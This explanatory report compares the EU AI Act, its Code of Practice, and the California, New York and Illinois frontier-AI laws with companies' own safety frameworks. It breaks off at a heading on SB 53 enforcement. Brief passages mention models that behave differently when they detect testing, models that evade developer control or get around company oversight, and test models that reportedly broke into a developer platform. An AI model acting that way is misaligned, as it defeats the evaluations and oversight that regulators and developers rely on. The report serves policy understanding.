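# Aligning binding rules for frontier AI models with company safety frameworks across jurisdictions

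## What are the rules and frameworks that might be aligned?

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that place safety duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models. Many of those companies had already written and voluntarily published their own rules for how they test a new model for severe risks and what they do if the tests go badly. Companies have also signed promises to governments, in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026. These laws, company rules and promises were not designed as a set, and they overlap a good deal but differ in important places.

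### Which models the laws pick out

The laws concern general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces the EU AI Act's definition of such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model behind a chatbot that also writes software and translates contracts meets this definition, but a chess engine does not. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment. That definition works badly in a statute because which models qualify keeps changing and people disagree about how to rank capability.

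Legislators therefore based the threshold on training compute, which can be counted. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, through arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The three state laws start at 10^26, ten times higher, according to a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach the EU threshold and about four months to reach the state threshold.

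Compute is an attractive threshold because a developer knows the number early. The AI Act's recitals, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, note that training takes considerable planning, so a company can tell before it finishes a model that the model will exceed the threshold. Test results arrive later and are harder to trust. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, warns that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous capability. A high threshold also excludes most of the industry. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, stated that a handful of companies had made the systemic-risk models of the time.

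Compute is still only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is, and probably a weakening one. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve after their initial training, through further refinement and by using more computing power to work out an answer. New York's law counts some of that refinement, since its compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because the thresholds count training, they leave out the computing power a model uses to answer users.

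European legislators left some room for correction. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic-risk model, its AI Office can exempt a larger one, and Article 51, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets the Commission amend the threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) leaves the gap open, though its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require more legislation.

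The state laws also filter by company size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most duties fall only on "large" ones, with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's presumption involves no revenue test. So a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train is presumptively a systemic-risk model in Brussels and, if it is the biggest its developer has attempted, of no concern to the state laws at all. (The EU has a lower tier too. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* puts at 10^23 FLOP the line above which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Its provider owes things like a copyright policy and a public summary of training content; the safety duties discussed here come with systemic risk.)

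### Safety frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a company's written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability or risk. The first ones appeared in 2023. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to an update published between the two main editions of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

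The core of a company safety framework is a conditional promise. In an example from the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the developer promises to add stronger security, restrictions on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy one of those weapons. To keep such a promise, the company has to write the threshold down in advance. It then runs evaluations that try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would understate the risk, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the company applies the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

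Companies sometimes apply heightened safeguards without confirming that a model is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did so for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Each company decides how much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards and how much remaining risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate the decision about remaining risk before release.

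A model report describes the risks, tests and safeguards of one model, whereas a framework states general policy. Developers commonly published test results in a "model card" or "system card" before any law required it. The newer rules require a report, but for different readers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary companion to the AI Act, a company sends its report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market, and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. Under the state laws, a large frontier developer must publish its report, called a transparency report, no later than the day it deploys the model.

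### Who writes the rules, whom they bind and what a breach costs

A legislature passes a statute, which binds every company that fits its definitions, whether or not the company agrees. A company can't escape these laws by moving its head office, because New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, and the AI Act applies to models that a company deploys in the EU. One model from a San Francisco laboratory can therefore come under four laws. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

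A company framework binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. Unless a law backs the framework, the only certain consequence of breaking it is some damage to the company's reputation. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

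The state laws now require a large frontier developer to publish a framework, and the developer risks a fine if it fails to follow it. The company still chooses much of what goes in. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to check their claims.

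Commitments to governments are looser. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI instruments, now counts 20 signatories. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Officials and companies usually negotiate such texts, which cover only those who sign. A signatory that falls short faces political pressure rather than the fine a statute would bring. That pressure can be fairly specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an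 external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

The Code of Practice falls between a statute and a company framework. Independent experts drafted it, no legislature voted on it, and companies may decline to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter; Meta refused. But the duties behind the Code are in the AI Act and apply whether or not a company signs. A provider (the EU's term for a company that places a model on the market) that signs can use the Code to show that it complies. Meta must instead satisfy the Commission by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The Code's content also combines company and external rules, since each signatory writes its own safety framework but must cover the topics the Code prescribes, send the framework to the AI Office and carry it out.

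### How the rules arrived

The laws look so much like the companies' own documents because more demanding bills failed first. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. He commissioned an expert report instead, and the following year signed SB 53, which centres on published frameworks. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

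| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The first companies publish safety frameworks |
| May 2024 | 16 developers sign the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice appears |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, effective January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
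| Mid-2026 | Illinois approves SB 315 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce the general-purpose model duties |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and the first parts of SB 315 take effect |
| January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties take effect |

Enforcement has barely started. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The list of laws may also grow. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI proposals in the US Congress.

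### What it would mean to align them

Harmonisation means making rules compatible enough that one set of practices, tests or documents can satisfy several authorities. The rules need not be identical. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. If an event counts in both states, a developer that reports it within 72 hours meets both deadlines without a change to either law. Companies can handle differences in the risks covered the same way. The Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation and SB 53 does not, so a company can assess the longer list of risks everywhere.

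Documents are harder to align. The state laws require a report that the public can read, while the AI Office expects one that describes the model's architecture, which a company has commercial and security reasons to keep confidential. A company could use the same tests for both reports, but probably not the same text. Authorities can also close a gap between their requirements if one accepts compliance with another's rule (equivalence) or several accept each other's tests and audits (mutual recognition).

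Alignment would save companies duplicated work, and the US government has said it wants a federal law that reduces the burden of a patchwork of state laws. CSIS wants a federal framework too, but values the states as places to try different approaches. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote that the variety of company frameworks hampers coordination but may also show which methods work best. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know which are best, so agreeing on one template early risks locking in the wrong one.

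The question is whether a developer can run one safety process that satisfies every authority without leaving the public less well protected. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of whether a large developer has followed its framework; California requires none. The two states' rules would align if California adopted the audit requirement or if Illinois dropped it. Either change would give the developer a single process, but if Illinois dropped the requirement, neither state would require an independent check.

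## What does EU law require of model providers?

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, and a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Every provider must provide documentation, and providers of systemic-risk models must also do safety work. The Act describes that safety work in a few lines, so most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice.

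### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains four duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
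- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have reserved their works from text and data mining (the automated copying that gathers training data);
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers have to publish only the summary of their training content, so a provider whose model stays below the systemic-risk tier can comply fully without publishing anything about safety.

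An annex lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the compute used to train it and the energy it consumed. The Commission can prescribe how companies measure compute and energy consumption, so that it can compare and verify their figures.

Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. The first two duties do not apply if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider has published the weights and the information on architecture and usage. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of such open-source models have the same safety duties as other providers of models with systemic risk.

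A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Most businesses that adapt a model for their own customers use far less.

Two of the Code's three chapters cover these general duties. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* condenses the two documentation duties into three measures and provides a form to fill in. The copyright chapter (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) commits signatories to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it.

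### When a model carries systemic risk

A model qualifies for the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law firm Steptoe explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 FLOP presumption is a proxy for these capabilities.

A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six operations per parameter (one adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

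6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That model is just above the threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends.

Article 52 lets the provider contest the presumption by arguing, in the same notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A plausible case would be a model that took a lot of compute to train but is far less capable than the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

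The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union, so wide use can favour designation even if the model isn't especially large. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

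### What Article 55 adds

A provider of an upper-tier model has four further duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay (the Code adds deadlines). It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

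Article 55 sets out its obligations in less than a page. It doesn't list dangerous capabilities, set a level of risk at which a company must stop, or mention safety frameworks.

The Act is also less clear than it should be about how far its duties apply before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), treats this as a structural gap. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so on a strict reading the Act's duties may not have applied to them.

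Providers' obligations appear to begin before a model is released. Article 55, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle starts at its main training run. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the rules cover the whole life cycle.

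The gap probably matters little for a model that its developer later sells in the EU, because the developer must account for the development risks by the time of release. The hard case is a company that keeps its strongest model in-house. A recital to the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could try to rely on that recital.

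### The Code's safety process

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is much like the companies' own frameworks, but it has more steps and adds oversight by a regulator.

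A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must state who in the company is responsible for what. The framework must also estimate when a model will reach the company's next risk tier and describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any say in the decision to proceed. It must set trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which the company will run lighter tests during development. The company does the full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

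The company then identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to deceive or steer large numbers of people.

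The company also has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them its model could cause on a systemic scale. The Code's examples range from accidents in critical infrastructure to the concentration of power. Since each company makes this judgement for itself, two signatories with similar models could end up with different lists of systemic risks.

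For each risk on its list, the company develops scenarios for how the harm could occur, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations have to match what a capable misuser could get out of the model. If such a person would fine-tune the model or connect it to other software, the testers must try that too, which makes the test much harder to pass than one that only checks whether a chatbot refuses a question about nerve agents.

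The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. It must also leave a safety margin because the estimates are uncertain. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the release, or withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again.

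The Code standardises the procedure much more than the outcome, because it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A signatory could set its biological-weapons tier higher than a competitor does and still follow every step. The AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can object, but it has no official figure for acceptable risk to cite. The Code's drafters had little choice, since neither governments nor researchers have agreed on one.

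Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and releasing the model to a few customers first. Under a separate security commitment, the company must write down a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups, plus any others the company expects given the model's capabilities. This commitment lapses if anyone can already download a more capable model, because a thief would then gain little from stealing the weaker one.

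The company brings all of this together for the AI Office in the model report. There it explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The regulator can later check whether any of those conditions have occurred. If a company wrote that its reasoning depended on users having no access to the model's weights, and the weights leaked, the company would have to reopen the assessment.

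Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own testers. They are exempt if they searched in good time and found nobody suitable, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The "similarly safe" exemption lets a company skip the outside evaluation and some of the updating for, say, a cheaper version of a model it already sells. The company needs a reference model that either completed the full process or went on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight capability benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference that would increase the risk. This is a sensible way to save work, but it relies on quick benchmarks to detect new dangers, and a reference model that predates the Code may never have gone through its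 process.

Companies that sign take on the following timetable. The first line comes from the Act and the rest from the Code.

| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it |
| Confirm the safety framework | Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
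| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By the day the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and acts in good faith |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months |
| Update the model report | When there is reason to think its conclusions no longer hold; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

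### What a signature is worth

Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but only until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard made at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with their duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Signing the Code does not bring this "presumption of conformity", despite frequent claims in summaries that it does. Article 55(2), which activeMind.legal reproduces, draws the same distinction for systemic-risk models.

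A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law until someone shows otherwise. A signatory of the Code must still demonstrate its compliance. The Code gives it a recognised way to do so, but the Commission can find its case inadequate. Samwald and colleagues warn at the opening of their chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing the Code and then ignoring its measures is even weaker evidence.

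Signing the Code brings some practical benefits. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, so they know in advance what officials will ask about. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. I think predictability is the more valuable benefit for a large company with a compliance department.

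The signatories also include Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48, which cites the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore relies on the Code to show compliance with Article 55, but must show in its own way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53.

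Meta, which did not sign the Code, argued in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The guidelines suggest that a company which has to show "alternative adequate means" compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also say the company should expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The Code is therefore the benchmark even for a company that rejected it. Meta's one real advantage from not signing is that it can argue that a particular measure in the Code goes further than Article 55 requires.

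### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It delayed nothing for general-purpose models and left the two tiers of duties, the compute threshold, the Commission's powers over models and the fines unchanged.

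A few changes affect model providers, including one to the status of the Code. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The replacement text removes that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. This makes the Code a little less like law than it might have become. It also creates an inconsistency, because Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code.

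The Omnibus also changes who supervises AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model will usually have one regulator for both. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

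The amended Act's newest prohibition applies to AI systems rather than models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. These fines are higher than those for breaches of Articles 53 and 55.

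### Powers and fines

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Few of those models are still near the frontier.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and information from a provider. If the answers aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can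 also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider may offer commitments at this stage, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under the Omnibus, officials investigating an AI system may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The articles on models contain no equivalent powers, so an inquiry into a model depends more on what the company hands over and what evaluators can learn from the model.

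Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation.

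### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, though sources differ on the exact day. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most likely, the AI Office sent the letters on Monday 24 August and the public heard about them on Saturday 29 August. Huxiu gives 29 August as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that she posted about them that weekend.

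According to Mondaq, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office to provide those summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Most of the letters were apparently about training data, though press reports tend to describe both sets as a single safety inquiry into 30 companies. The Commission didn't publish the recipients' names. Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies and notes that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

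According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the amended rules for AI systems, that phrase means a request that a company may decline to answer. But Mondaq treats the requests to model providers as binding, and Article 101 supports that reading because it provides for a fine if a provider ignores a request under Article 91. A provider would therefore be unwise to assume from the title that it may decline to answer.

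In September the Commission began to talk about its stronger powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering a question about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. That would matter more than the threat of a recall, because the power to evaluate models is of little use to an office that can't run difficult evaluations.

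By November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the AI Act requires external experts to test very capable models. But Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, and a recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". The explicit commitment to use outside evaluators is in the Code, which doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. If the Commission fines a company like Meta for testing its models only in-house, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide which reading is right.

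The AI Office had also just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible, but as far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not opened one against a model provider or imposed a fine under these rules.

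## What do the US state laws require of frontier developers?

California's SB 53 was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. New York and Illinois have since copied its definitions and most of its duties almost word for word, and added a few provisions of their own.

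### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big technology group counts as large. The law applies to a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which can be months before the model is finished.

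| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model at release | ✓ | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | ✓ | |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | ✓ | |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | ✓ | |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | | ✓ |
| Summarise risk assessments in the release report | | ✓ |
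| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | | ✓ |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff | | ✓ |

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that releases a frontier model and publishes nothing about it breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. This gap probably affects few companies, since few with less than $500 million in revenue can pay for training on this scale, though a well-funded start-up could.

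From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and very little else, so the definition determines how much the law covers. The harm must come from a single incident that either kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion. The developer's work on the model must also contribute materially to the harm, by one of three routes:

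- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable. California's law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

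The second route leaves out some large harms. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write the code for an attack on a hospital network, while its members choose the targets and check each step. The damage could exceed $1 billion, but the attack seems to fall outside the definition because people supervised it. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers help with cyberattacks whether or not a human directs them. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates. If a model helped with 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

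### The company writes the rule

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
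- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
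- governing itself so that all this actually happens;
- managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 sets no threshold and prescribes no safeguard under any of these headings. Its central mechanism is the penalty clause, under which the state enforces rules that large developers choose for themselves. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" has broken the law.

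For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before it is released. If the developer releases a model without those tests, it violates the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Another developer that promised only to consider outside testing could legally release the same model without it, as long as it had considered it.

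Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the change can take effect before the public sees it. The law sets no standard for what counts as a good justification.

A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

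In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature criticised developers' voluntary reporting as inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory and standardises the headings, but two companies can still report different thresholds under the same heading, which makes them hard to compare.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough to release, as well as whether its developer had followed the required procedures. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Its shutdown requirement would have applied before training began, and developers would have needed an independent audit every year.

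SB 53 followed the recommendations of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. In a committee analysis, California State Assembly staff described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements and its ban on unreasonable risk.

The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. The ban would have let the state challenge a release in court even if the developer had followed all of its own procedures. Under SB 53, the state has to find a broken promise, a misleading statement or a missing document.

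### Released models and unreleased ones

Developers must produce a transparency report for new models and for substantially modified versions of old ones. For smaller developers, the report contains basic product information: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact the company.

A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include these summaries in the system card it would have published anyway. Because the law requires only summaries, readers learn what the company concluded but may not see enough evidence to check it.

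A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company therefore never has to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps in-house.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the Office in writing. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act, which leaves it debatable whether models that never reach the market are covered.

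The company's duty to send summaries of its assessments is somewhat limited, because its own framework largely determines which assessments it makes. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so residents can't use them to find out whether a developer was worried about an unreleased model.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the same Office. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed.

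### Protection for employees

California has no inspectors and no compulsory audit, so it depends heavily on people inside the companies to reveal a breach. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop safety staff from reporting certain concerns, or punish them for reporting. The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

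SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees have specific protection for reporting a serious danger, even if the company has not violated SB 53. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. That law protects reports of legal violations, so the engineer may have no protection if the danger involves no violation.

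If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. Companies may prefer this channel because it lets them fix a problem before a regulator hears of it.

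### Who can enforce SB 53

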